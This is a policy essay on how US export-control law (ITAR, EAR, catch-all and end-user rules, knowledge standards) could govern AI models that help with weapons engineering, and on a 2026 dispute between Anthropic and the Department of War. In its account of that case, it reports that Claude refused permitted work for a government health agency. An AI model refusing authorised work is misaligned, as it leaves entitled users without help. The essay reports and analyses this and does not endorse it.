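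Commerce later extended this approach, deciding in 2011 that a cloud company doesn't need deemed export licences for foreign staff who maintain its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). BIS then issued an opinion on an online shop whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* took the opinion to mean that remote use alone doesn't export the software.

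These opinions support the Harvard Law Review essay's view that access to a model isn't an export of the model. They are weaker support for the claim that the model's answers aren't exports. A customer who rents a computer supplies the program and the data, so any controlled output originates with the customer, whereas a language model supplies much of the engineering itself.

Design software also does calculations its users couldn't do by hand, and its maker isn't considered an exporter of their drawings. An AI company could fairly compare its model to such software when a user already has a design and wants to convert units or run a standard calculation. The comparison fails when the user only describes a goal and the model makes the design choices. The company then looks more like an engineering consultancy, which wouldn't be exempt from the ITAR just because its client had asked the questions.

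Under the ITAR, it also matters less whether anything was shipped, because a defense service requires only that someone furnish assistance to a foreign person. A model isn't a legal person, so the government would have to attribute the help to the developer, the startup or both. Either could argue that "furnishing assistance" implies that somebody decided to help, and that an automatic reply to an unknown user is more like selling a manual. This argument might succeed, because the definition doesn't address automated help.

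American sanctions law already treats remote software as a service. Export Law Blog complains that agencies contradict each other when a cloud user is in Iran, because Commerce may see no export while the Treasury's sanctions office sees an illegal export of a service. The example also shows that the government can regulate what software does for a foreign user without first deciding whether the software has moved.

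### Foreign users inside the United States

The deemed export rule also applies to a model's answers, so an answer that contains technical data is an export if a French engineer reads it in Ohio. Giving the same answer to an American there is legal, but the AI company usually can't tell a user's nationality.

Not knowing that a user is foreign may not be a good defence. In 2015 the State Department maintained that posting technical data online without authorisation violates the ITAR even if the poster doesn't know that a foreigner will read it. An AI company that offers its model to the public surely knows that some of its users are foreign. It could respond that a chat reply, unlike a public web page, goes to only one person, who may well be American.

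### Model weights and the 2026 rules

Commerce has also tried to control the models themselves. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a January 2025 rule that created controls on the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with a very large amount of computing. A company that copied such weights to a foreign data centre might have needed a licence, but it would not have been exporting weights if it kept them in the United States and let foreigners query the model.

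Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and would issue a replacement later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A year later, Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* still treated this as a pause in enforcement. It explains guidance of 31 May 2026 that an older licence requirement for advanced chips remains in force and applies to companies headquartered in China even when they receive the chips in another country. The guidance concerns hardware and doesn't settle the status of a model's answers.

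Another rule from 2026 does cover remote use, but indirectly. Exporters of certain AI chips to China must confirm that no prohibited user will get access to them, even remotely, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports. The Chinese buyer must also vet its own customers. Commerce can thus use conditions on the hardware licence to restrict remote access without calling it an export. Its short-lived order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted remote access more directly, but the order's legal basis is still in dispute.

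The main competing views could both be right, because the Harvard essay is mostly about access to a model, while Rozenshtein's suggestion concerns the content of a particular answer. Access would then be a service outside the EAR, but an answer containing controlled technology would still be an export. The ITAR might also cover help that contains no controlled information, if the government can show that a company furnished it.

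### Tutoring and routine code

A rule about assistance could easily prohibit too much. An engineer at a foreign arms company might ask a model to explain how to invert a matrix, and need the answer for a missile. Under a literal reading of the rule, the explanation is "assistance (including training)" in designing a defense article. Another engineer there might ask for a faster sorting routine, which will end up in a targeting program. Students and web developers send thousands of requests like these every day, and a classifier that tried to catch the two engineers would have to flag all of them.

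The objection is right about the wording of the ITAR, and the State Department has largely accepted it. Its 2015 proposal would have exempted instruction in commonly taught principles, much as the definition of technical data does. Its 2024 proposal included a similar exemption for its new categories of military and intelligence assistance, but only for advice "entirely composed" of such principles. One remark about the missile could therefore remove the exemption for the whole lesson. An AI company would do better to follow the 2015 version, and should judge the remark separately from the mathematics.

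Routine services need their own exemption. In 2024 the State Department proposed to exclude translation, medical, legal, financial and administrative services from both new categories, and ordinary business computing from the intelligence category. A usage policy could adopt most of that list, so that an arms company could still use a model for payroll. Exempting translation is riskier, because translating a missile's repair manual helps someone repair the missile.

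None of this settles the case of the sorting routine. A better test is the 2015 proposal's distinction between installing an item in a weapon and integrating the two. Putting a radio in the dashboard of a military vehicle is installation if the only changes to the vehicle are to make the radio fit. Putting a civilian engine in a destroyer is integration if engineers have to modify the ship to make the engine work. A general sorting routine that the user pastes in unchanged is like the radio, while code that a model writes specifically for a weapon's own sensors and controls is like the engine.

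Under the proposal, integration also includes introducing software to make a weapon operate, so fitting an open-source autopilot to a rocket would be prohibited even though the autopilot is public and harmless. That seems the right result, and neither the public-information exemption nor the "specially designed" test would produce it.

Existing law also distinguishes between restoring a weapon and improving it. The Code of Federal Regulations lets American companies maintain many American-made weapons for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden without a separate agreement, provided that the work doesn't improve the weapon's performance, though it may make the weapon more reliable. This distinction works for a government that already knows who owns the weapon and has approved its sale. It is of little use for an experimental rocket that has never flown properly, since fixing the software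 both repairs and improves the rocket.

An integration test would still let a patient user collect general-purpose pieces and assemble them without help. That is a real weakness, but the alternative is to treat ordinary programming as suspect. The engineer with the explosives could get a standard Kalman filter and an explanation of how it works, but the model would have to refuse to fit the filter to the armed drone or work out why the last drone missed.

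## Purpose, recipient and knowledge

A model can refuse to fit a filter to an armed drone only if something in the conversation shows that the drone is armed. Exporters face much the same problem with ordinary goods. A company that sells hydraulic fluid can't tell from the product whether its customer services airliners or fighter jets, so some American export rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer and the buyer's plans.

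### When an ordinary item needs a licence

The US government created its catch-all controls on unlisted items in the early 1990s, according to CSET. The missile rule, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, is the most relevant to drone engineers. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, down to a bolt, if the exporter knows that it will help someone design, make, operate or maintain:

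1. a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, in or by a country on a list that the government keeps for this purpose;
2. a rocket or drone of any range that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world (the government nuclear programmes of NATO's nuclear powers are exempt); or
3. any rocket or drone in or by a listed country, if the exporter can't determine its range or whether it will deliver such weapons.

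The first case has no payload threshold and doesn't require a military purpose, so it covers a survey drone that can fly 300 kilometres. In the third case, an exporter's lack of knowledge counts against them. An AI company could apply that idea narrowly. If a user is clearly building a guided rocket and won't explain what it is for, the model could give only general explanations until they do.

A separate BIS rule, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers military customers. It defines a military end use as either building an item into something on the munitions list or among Commerce's own military entries, or doing anything that "supports or contributes to" designing, making, installing, operating or maintaining such a thing. Any one of these activities is enough, whereas the EAR's definition of "use" technology requires all six of its activities.

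Military end users are a country's armed services, national guard, national police and most of its government intelligence organisations, along with anyone else whose actions or functions are intended to support military end uses. A private company that repairs tanks therefore qualifies.

The rule's scope depends on the country. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item subject to the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's policy is to refuse licences for nearly everything except basic food and medicine. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only listed items, including large shipments of depleted uranium shielding, certain fibres for composites and certain hydraulic fluids. A seller of one of those fluids would need a licence to supply a Chinese company that services fighter jets, but this rule would not require one to supply a Chinese airline or the Japanese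 air force.

A usage policy could borrow the definition of a military end user, because it depends on what an organisation does rather than what it calls itself. The definition also includes the police, which would surprise most readers. The definition of military end use is too broad to borrow in full. It covers anything that "supports" the operation of an army lorry, including its tyres and its mechanics' rota, whereas Anthropic lets even an arms manufacturer use Claude for rotas.

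### Notices and lists

The government often knows more about a buyer than the seller does, and it can send the seller an is-informed letter requiring a licence when it considers the risk of a forbidden use "unacceptable". A senior BIS official may give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days. According to BIS, if the goods are already on their way, the exporter has to stop until it has a licence. An exporter that has received no notice must still act on what it knows.

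BIS also gives this warning publicly, through the Entity List. The list names people and organisations that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how officials will treat an application. CSET gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese chip company that BIS listed for allegedly trying to obtain American items to support China's military modernisation.

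A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, it needs "specific and articulable facts" but not proof of a violation. It can list an organisation for reasons outside the organisation's control, such as a government persistently stopping American officials from checking where goods went. Listed organisations can ask the committee to remove them. The committee can't use this section to list Americans, which is a serious limitation for an AI company because its most harmful user may be in the United States.

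BIS can also list an address without a name, for example when several listed companies use it. The restrictions in that entry then apply to every company at the address. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be a payment card that several banned accounts have used.

Party lists are easy to evade by setting up a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule counts direct and indirect holdings and adds the owners' shares together. If one listed company owns 30% of a drone maker and another owns 20%, the drone maker falls under the rule. If the drone maker owns half of a software firm, the software firm does too, although the two listed companies' combined stake in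 it is only 25%.

The rule has been suspended for most of the time it has existed. The United States suspended it from 10 November 2025 in exchange for China's suspension of new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. For now, the list covers only the organisations it names and their branches that aren't legally separate. The trade deal didn't make the software firm in the example any less risky, so an AI company that wants an ownership test shouldn't make it depend on whether the US rule is in force.

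### What it means to know

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" is wider than the everyday one, so it can cover sellers who are not sure what a buyer will do with their goods. According to BIS, it includes positive knowledge that something is true or is substantially certain to happen, and also "awareness of a high probability" of it. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them (wilful blindness). "Reason to know" has the same meaning in the regulations.

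The high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and also appears in the American law against foreign bribery, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement notes. In bribery cases, companies often pay through agents, and some prefer not to know where the money goes. Neither the definition nor its examples give a percentage. Because the definition refers to awareness, an exporter who honestly missed a clue seems to have a better defence than one who saw it and shipped anyway.

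BIS also publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance on how to act under this standard. Without red flags, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. If a red flag appears, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and then review all the information again. The sale can go ahead if the answer explains the flag. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS, because going ahead risks a finding that the exporter "knew".

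The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind". A company mustn't, for instance, tell its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning what a product is for. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so staff need to know where to report a suspicion.

BIS (2004) proposed amending the definition of knowledge and adding a "safe harbor", legal protection that would depend on how exporters dealt with red flags. The definition has not changed, and the current guidance offers no such protection. An exporter who asks sensible questions is probably safe, but has no guarantee.

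An AI provider resembles a bank more than an exporter, because it sees a small part of what many customers do. MassPoint PLLC explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts that exporters usually know more than banks about the goods, but a bank still can't unreasonably rely on a customer's assurances. BIS recommends that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia. An AI company whose model runs inside other companies' products could ask those companies to do similar checks.

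### Intent, place and ownership in AI policies

Usage policies mostly don't need to define knowledge, because they are addressed to users, who know what they themselves are doing, but the omission matters for developers. Anthropic forbids developers to give anyone access in violation of its policy on supported regions, and the rule does not require that the developer knew where the person was. Anthropic also holds developers responsible for the actions of any agents they build. A knowledge standard would give a developer who took reasonable care and was deceived a better case.

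Anthropic's threshold for acting is much lower than "high probability". It can act if it suspects that a user *may* have violated the policy. That lets the company act early on weapons, but an honest engineer could also lose an account over one odd conversation.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy do refer to intent. The policy forbids compiling dossiers on people "in order to" harass or harm them, and products that use deception "with the intent" of causing emotional harm. Since Anthropic uses such wording elsewhere, its absence from the weapons section is probably deliberate. The weapons rule applies to a hobbyist who builds an armed drone for fun as well as to an insurgent.

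Location is a cruder test. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in some countries, including China, and in September 2025 it extended the restriction to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, even if they reach the models through a cloud service. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An Anthropic executive put the cost at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

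The two ownership tests look alike, but the suspended federal rule depends on whether officials have investigated and named the owner, while Anthropic's depends on where the owner is headquartered. Anthropic's test therefore covers a Singapore toy maker with a harmless Chinese parent, and the federal rule does not. The tests also differ slightly on even joint ventures, because exactly 50% ownership is enough for the federal rule but not for Anthropic's.

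### Red flags in a chat

BIS lists 29 red flags, about a third of which concern advanced chips and computing. Some of the others convert quite well into signs an AI provider could look for.

| Published red flag | Possible equivalent in an AI service | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is reluctant to discuss the end use | The user avoids a question about what the vehicle is for | Yes, if the model asks |
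| The product doesn't fit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated lasers | A crop-spraying firm wants software that chases cars | Only if it knows the business |
| The buyer doesn't understand the product but still wants it | The user can't explain the project but wants a finished program | Yes, though many beginners look the same |
| The buyer has little or no business background | The account is new and has no history | Yes, but this describes every new user |
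| The shipping route is abnormal | The connection comes through a distant country | Partly, since a VPN can hide the real location |
| Someone altered the item for a more advanced use that would need a licence | Civilian autopilot code arrives with weapon functions added | Yes, if the user uploads that part |
| A new customer wants an item designed for a customer now on the Entity List | A new account continues a banned account's project | Yes, if the provider keeps records and compares them |
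| Packaging doesn't match the shipment | Nothing similar | No |

An AI provider has less information than an exporter, which at least knows where it shipped its goods. The provider doesn't know what the user has attached to a drone, whether someone else is using the account, or whether the user took the difficult half of the project to another company's model.

Most of these signs are also weak on their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 people who ask for flight-control help is building a weapon, and that some sign is 50 times as common among those people as among everyone else. The sign then raises the chance that a user is building a weapon from 0.01% to about 0.5%, so about 199 out of every 200 users who show it are not building one. A second sign of the same strength raises the chance to about 20%, and a third to about 93%. The last two figures assume that the signs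 are independent, which they seldom are. For example, a beginner is likely to have both a new account and a vague project.

So a single sign falls far short of a "high probability" and can justify a question but not a ban. BIS likewise expects an exporter only to ask questions at that stage. The arithmetic is also a reason to review whole accounts, since three weak signs rarely appear in the same message.

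### One request from four users

Suppose a student, an agricultural drone firm, a defence contractor and an anonymous user all ask how to tune a controller to keep a small fixed-wing drone on course in gusty wind when it loses its satellite signal. Textbooks contain a general answer, and all four should probably get it. Suppose they then ask for code fitted to their own aircraft.

The student says the drone is for a university competition and uploads the rules. Nothing about this is suspicious, so the model should write the code. An exporter in the same position wouldn't have to ring the university to check. If the university were on the Entity List, the exporter might need a licence to send it the code, but an AI provider often won't know where the student is enrolled.

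The agricultural firm has an obvious need for a drone that flies straight. The missile catch-all could still be stricter with this firm than either company's usage policy is. When the firm is in a listed country, an exporter needs a licence even to help it spray wheat if the exporter knows the drones can fly 300 kilometres or can't find out their range. An AI company can't issue licences, so it would do better to help and watch for requests that don't suit a farm. If the firm later asked for help making the drone follow a moving vehicle, the company should ask why, although the firm might want to refill the drone's tanks from a truck.

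The provider knows the most about the customer when it is a defence contractor. But contractors also make unarmed drones for mapping or target practice, so the customer's identity doesn't settle whether the provider can help. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the contractor can probably have the code for a mapping drone, but can't have it for an armed one unless a government contract changes the terms. Export restrictions also depend on the contractor's country. If the contractor is Russian, the military end-use rule covers any item subject to the EAR. For a Chinese contractor, that rule covers the code only if it is on the special list, though the missile rule might also apply.

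The anonymous account has given no purpose. Most people don't explain why they want code, so this isn't a red flag, but refusing to answer a question about purpose is. The model could ask what the aircraft carries and how it will be used. If the user says that it photographs coastlines and the rest of the conversation is consistent with that, the model should help. If the user ignores the question and repeats the request, the model can explain the method and leave the fitting to the user.

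Any rule that relies on purpose gives users some reason to lie. The contractor with an armed drone is refused because it states its real purpose, while an anonymous user with the same drone may get the code by inventing a purpose related to coastlines.

### How far context can be trusted

Purpose tests can be evaded. The Yemeni cell hid what its software was for and got some of it written. But a false purpose is harder to maintain over weeks of engineering, because the user also has to supply flight logs, dimensions and error messages, and a rocket's flight log doesn't look like a camera drone's. Under the missile rule, export officials treat a buyer's assurances as one of several factors in a licensing decision, alongside the nature of the end use and how much the export would contribute. A usage policy should treat a stated purpose the same way, as something that can lower suspicion about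 an ambiguous request but can't excuse code that is plainly for a weapon.

Nationality is much weaker evidence. Hardly anyone of any nationality is building a missile, so knowing a user's nationality tells a developer almost nothing about a particular request. A rule based on nationality would also miss domestic attackers, and it would affect many business systems. After the June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for the models inside their sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems. Developers who screened users by nationality might also have to explain how this fits with Anthropic's ban on discrimination by national origin.

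Anthropic's argument for its regional rule is better than one based on the character of a company's employees, because it concerns a government's power over the company. It is a fair reason to turn down a corporate customer, but a poor way to find weapons work, partly because people in China can still reach officially blocked American chatbots through VPNs, according to The Decoder. The ownership rule is harder to evade with a VPN, but it requires the provider to find out who owns the customer.

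Identity checks would make some of these signals more reliable, but they would also reduce privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages from the same accounts they use for engineering, and a leak that linked those conversations to passports would do serious harm. A provider can limit this risk by answering general questions without identifying the user and checking only the few users who want help that it would otherwise block, as verified-access programmes do.

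Protecting privacy can also conflict with the advice not to self-blind. A company that deletes conversations quickly will miss patterns it could have found, whatever its motive. BIS's guidance targets companies that avoid information to escape responsibility. A sincere privacy rule is different, though an outsider might struggle to tell the two apart. Keeping short records of flagged conversations and deleting the rest would preserve most of the useful evidence.

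Judging only the text of each request, without its context, would be simpler for a company, but it would treat the two drone engineers alike whenever their code is the same. The company would have to either refuse the engineer building a parcel drone or help the other one arm a drone. Because weapon builders are so rare, a refusal would nearly always turn away an honest user, while answering a question about context would take that user perhaps a minute.

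Questions work less well when requests come automatically from other companies' software, as much of a model's traffic does, because the software may not be able to pass a question on to a person. The provider then has to ask the developer. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, a contract for schools, requires the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. The same clause in a drone company's contract would require the company to answer the provider's reasonable questions, and would give the provider a reason to suspend the account if it didn't.

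## Authorised military users

Under Anthropic's standard terms, a defence contractor can answer every question about its armed drone honestly and still get no help with it. The weapons clause doesn't separate whether the help is dangerous from whether the user may lawfully have it. Missile guidance code is dangerous whoever asks for it, but a defence ministry usually has a legal right to develop it and an insurgent doesn't.

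Export law treats whether an item is controlled and who may receive it as separate questions. A torpedo is on the munitions list whether the buyer is an allied navy or a smuggler, but only the navy can expect a licence. An AI company could similarly respond to a request for weapons help by checking the user's authorisation, rather than refusing automatically.

### Licences, conditions and exemptions

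An ITAR licence is narrow even for a trusted buyer. It normally lasts four years, and the State Department often adds conditions, known as provisos. A proviso might let an American engineer teach an ally's technicians to repair a radar but not explain how the radar distinguishes a missile from a bird. The buyer can't resell the item or use it for a different purpose without the department's consent, and for more sensitive equipment it must sign a certificate promising not to.

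Since 1 September 2024 the ITAR have exempted much of the defence trade between the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom from individual licence applications. The American company must be registered with the State Department, and the Australian or British one must be on a list of authorised users whom the governments have vetted. The transfer has to stay within the three countries, and the sender must keep records. Congress made the exemption conditional on the two allies having export controls comparable to America's.

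A drawing of a howitzer part is technical data, and equally dangerous, whether it goes to Bristol or Lyon, but under the exemption an authorised company in Bristol can usually receive it without a licence, while a company in Lyon needs one. Some technologies are on a separate list that the exemption doesn't cover, so even vetted companies in two very close allies need case-by-case approval for them. A usage policy could copy this arrangement fairly directly by exempting vetted users from its restrictions on conventional weapons but not from those on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

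### What AI companies offer instead

Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the contract's limits and the safeguards to be adequate. The policy doesn't limit these contracts to particular countries, but it seems to leave out private arms manufacturers. Contractors have, however, used Claude for the US Department of War under that department's terms.

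Private users can apply to Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs, but these adjust the company's safeguards and do not change its usage policy. The cyber programme, for example, only stops a classifier from blocking work that the policy already permits. A similar programme for missile engineers would have no permitted work to unblock until Anthropic added an exception to the weapons clause.

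Meta's policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbade military use and anything subject to the ITAR. In November 2024, the company announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama anyway, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta thus authorised users by category, much as an export control exemption does, but it can't monitor what they do with a model that runs on their own computers.

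OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, reached on 27 February 2026, permits "all lawful purposes", with limits. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This limit is mostly a promise to follow existing rules. The main rule, a Pentagon directive, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons.

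OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the Department can't loosen the limit by rewriting them. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. The second argument is persuasive for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but less so for software in a data centre that chooses targets and sends the coordinates to a missile.

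On 2 March the parties added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either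 limit and couldn't see how the Department used the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

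Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), calling the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day, though it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

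The Department relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of them in separate courts on 9 March. The California court temporarily blocked the government's actions that month, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The D.C. Circuit, the appeal court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. It upheld that designation by two votes to one in September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

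| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Did Anthropic pose one? | No. The law concerns covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms | Yes. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might stop it from doing needed work |
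| Had Claude refused government work? | A health agency using the commercial model met refusals, and Anthropic worked to fix them | Yes, more than once |
| What about Anthropic's question over a military operation? | An executive raised it with a supplier, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection | It left the Department unsure that Claude would perform |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated for public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
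| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the government acted first | Yes, after prompt notice |

The difference between the two laws explains some of this, because "any person" covers an American supplier much more easily than "adversary" does. But the judges also disagreed about how much to infer from the same few incidents. Lin gave weight to undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Department has it, and that the Department tests each new model before use. The government still feared that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt an update. That is possible, since no tester can try every prompt, but Lin pointed out that many other software suppliers could also corrupt their updates.

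OpenAI's agreement makes the Department's position harder to understand, because OpenAI's own classifiers give the company more technical control than Anthropic had. The Department could reply that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and so has no stated reason to block a lawful order.

The supply chain risk designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to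 a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that government lawyers told the California court a contractor could use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system. Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin struck down, so they may not apply to the surviving one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

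### Limiting a government's lawful use

The Department was always free to stop buying Claude. Lin accepted that it may choose any AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another. The courts had to decide what else the Department could do to a company that insisted on its own conditions. Export law is not much help with that question, because there the government sets the conditions. It limits what a company may do for a foreign buyer, and a licence never obliges the company to sell.

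The government's best argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive. Another worry is that a commander under missile attack can't wait for Anthropic to approve an exception. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

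Amodei replies that the law permits too much surveillance. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons because he thinks current models are too unreliable to run them. He accepts that these weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Department on improving them.

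The reliability argument is easier to defend. Manufacturers often refuse to sell a part for a use it might not survive, and this isn't usually seen as a veto over the customer. A limit based on reliability could also expire once the models are good enough. The surveillance argument depends on the bigger claim that a company should close a gap Congress has left open, although a company that declines to take part isn't changing the law for anyone else.

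How much power that gives the company depends on the market. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which weakens his complaint that it was seizing "veto power". But OpenAI describes its own red lines, including those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as generally shared by several leading laboratories. If every capable supplier enforced the same limit, the Department could not avoid it by switching suppliers.

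A company that wants to keep such limits should at least agree on the exceptions in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate during an operation. It should also ensure that the model a ministry receives doesn't refuse work the contract allows. The health agency had trouble because it used a commercial model with commercial safeguards, and that trouble was later used as evidence in a national security case.

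### A licence for conventional weapons work

Suppose a British firm with 12 employees makes small drones that ram attack drones in flight. Under Anthropic's standard terms, it can't use Claude to write the drones' tracking software, but a verification programme for conventional weapons could let the firm apply for permission.

Companies and public bodies with a lawful customer would qualify, but private individuals would not. The firm would supply details of its ownership, the names of the engineers who need access, any licence its own government requires and a letter from the defence ministry that will use the drones. The AI company should confirm the letter directly with the ministry. Official registration is weaker evidence. American arms manufacturers have to register with the State Department even if they never export, but registration mostly shows that a firm has filled in the forms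 and paid the fee.

The approval should resemble an ITAR licence, covering one project for a fixed period. The 12 employees might get a separate account on which the classifiers allow software for tracking and hitting other drones. If an engineer asked how to make the drone strike a car, the request would fall outside the approval and the ordinary rules would apply. The firm would have to report a new customer or owner, and it couldn't share the account with an unvetted subcontractor.

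Permission from the AI company wouldn't replace permission from the government. If a model's help counts as a defense service, the exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom might cover help to a British firm, as long as the AI company is registered, the firm is an authorised user and the technology isn't excluded. To help a Polish firm, the AI company would probably need an approved agreement.

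A refused applicant should get written reasons and a review by someone who didn't make the first decision. Suspensions need more care, because a firm that loses access halfway through a project may miss a delivery. Anthropic argued in California that the government should have heard its side before acting, and Lin agreed. The same reasoning applies well to a provider suspending a customer, although the Constitution doesn't require private companies to hear from customers first. In an emergency, the provider could suspend the account first and explain soon afterwards, as the law in the D.C. case allows agencies to do.

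### Who would benefit

Such a programme could easily favour large contractors. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and Lockheed Martin is better staffed for that kind of work than a 12-person drone firm, which has nobody to do it. The programme could also favour the home government, since an American AI company can check a letter from the Pentagon more easily than one from a small ministry abroad. That ministry might therefore wait the longest for an answer, even if its country has the most urgent need for air defence.

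Even without a programme for authorising military users, large contractors have an advantage over small firms. They can negotiate special terms, work through a government customer's contract, or hire more engineers to do the work the model refuses. A published application process would give small firms a route to access they now lack, particularly if the AI company accepted a ministry's sponsorship in place of a security clearance and set a deadline for its decisions. Vetting would still cost small firms more in proportion to their size.

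The bias towards the home government is harder to remove. An American company has to follow American export law, which already treats some allies better than others. It could still hold its own government to the same conditions as any other approved customer, but this may be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and no one contradicted this.

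## How the rules are enforced

A licence for conventional weapons work would have little effect if nobody checked that the drone firm kept to its terms. Export control officials can inspect a buyer's premises and fine the seller, and courts can imprison people. An AI company has no such powers, but it can read the conversations in which the work takes place, which officials seldom can.

### Records, inspections and penalties

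Enforcement begins with the exporter's records. A company decides which control-list entry, if any, covers each product, and records the decision and the reasons for it. Both the ITAR and the EAR generally require the company to keep its export records for five years. Investigators can then compare what the company knew with what it shipped. Poor record-keeping can itself bring a penalty. Edwards (2026) counts it among the technical failings that BIS pursued in early 2026.

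BIS also carries out end-use checks to find out whether a buyer is reliable or whether goods went where the exporter said they would. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped, although BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year. Even a system that requires permission in advance therefore relies mostly on paperwork before the sale and inspections after it.

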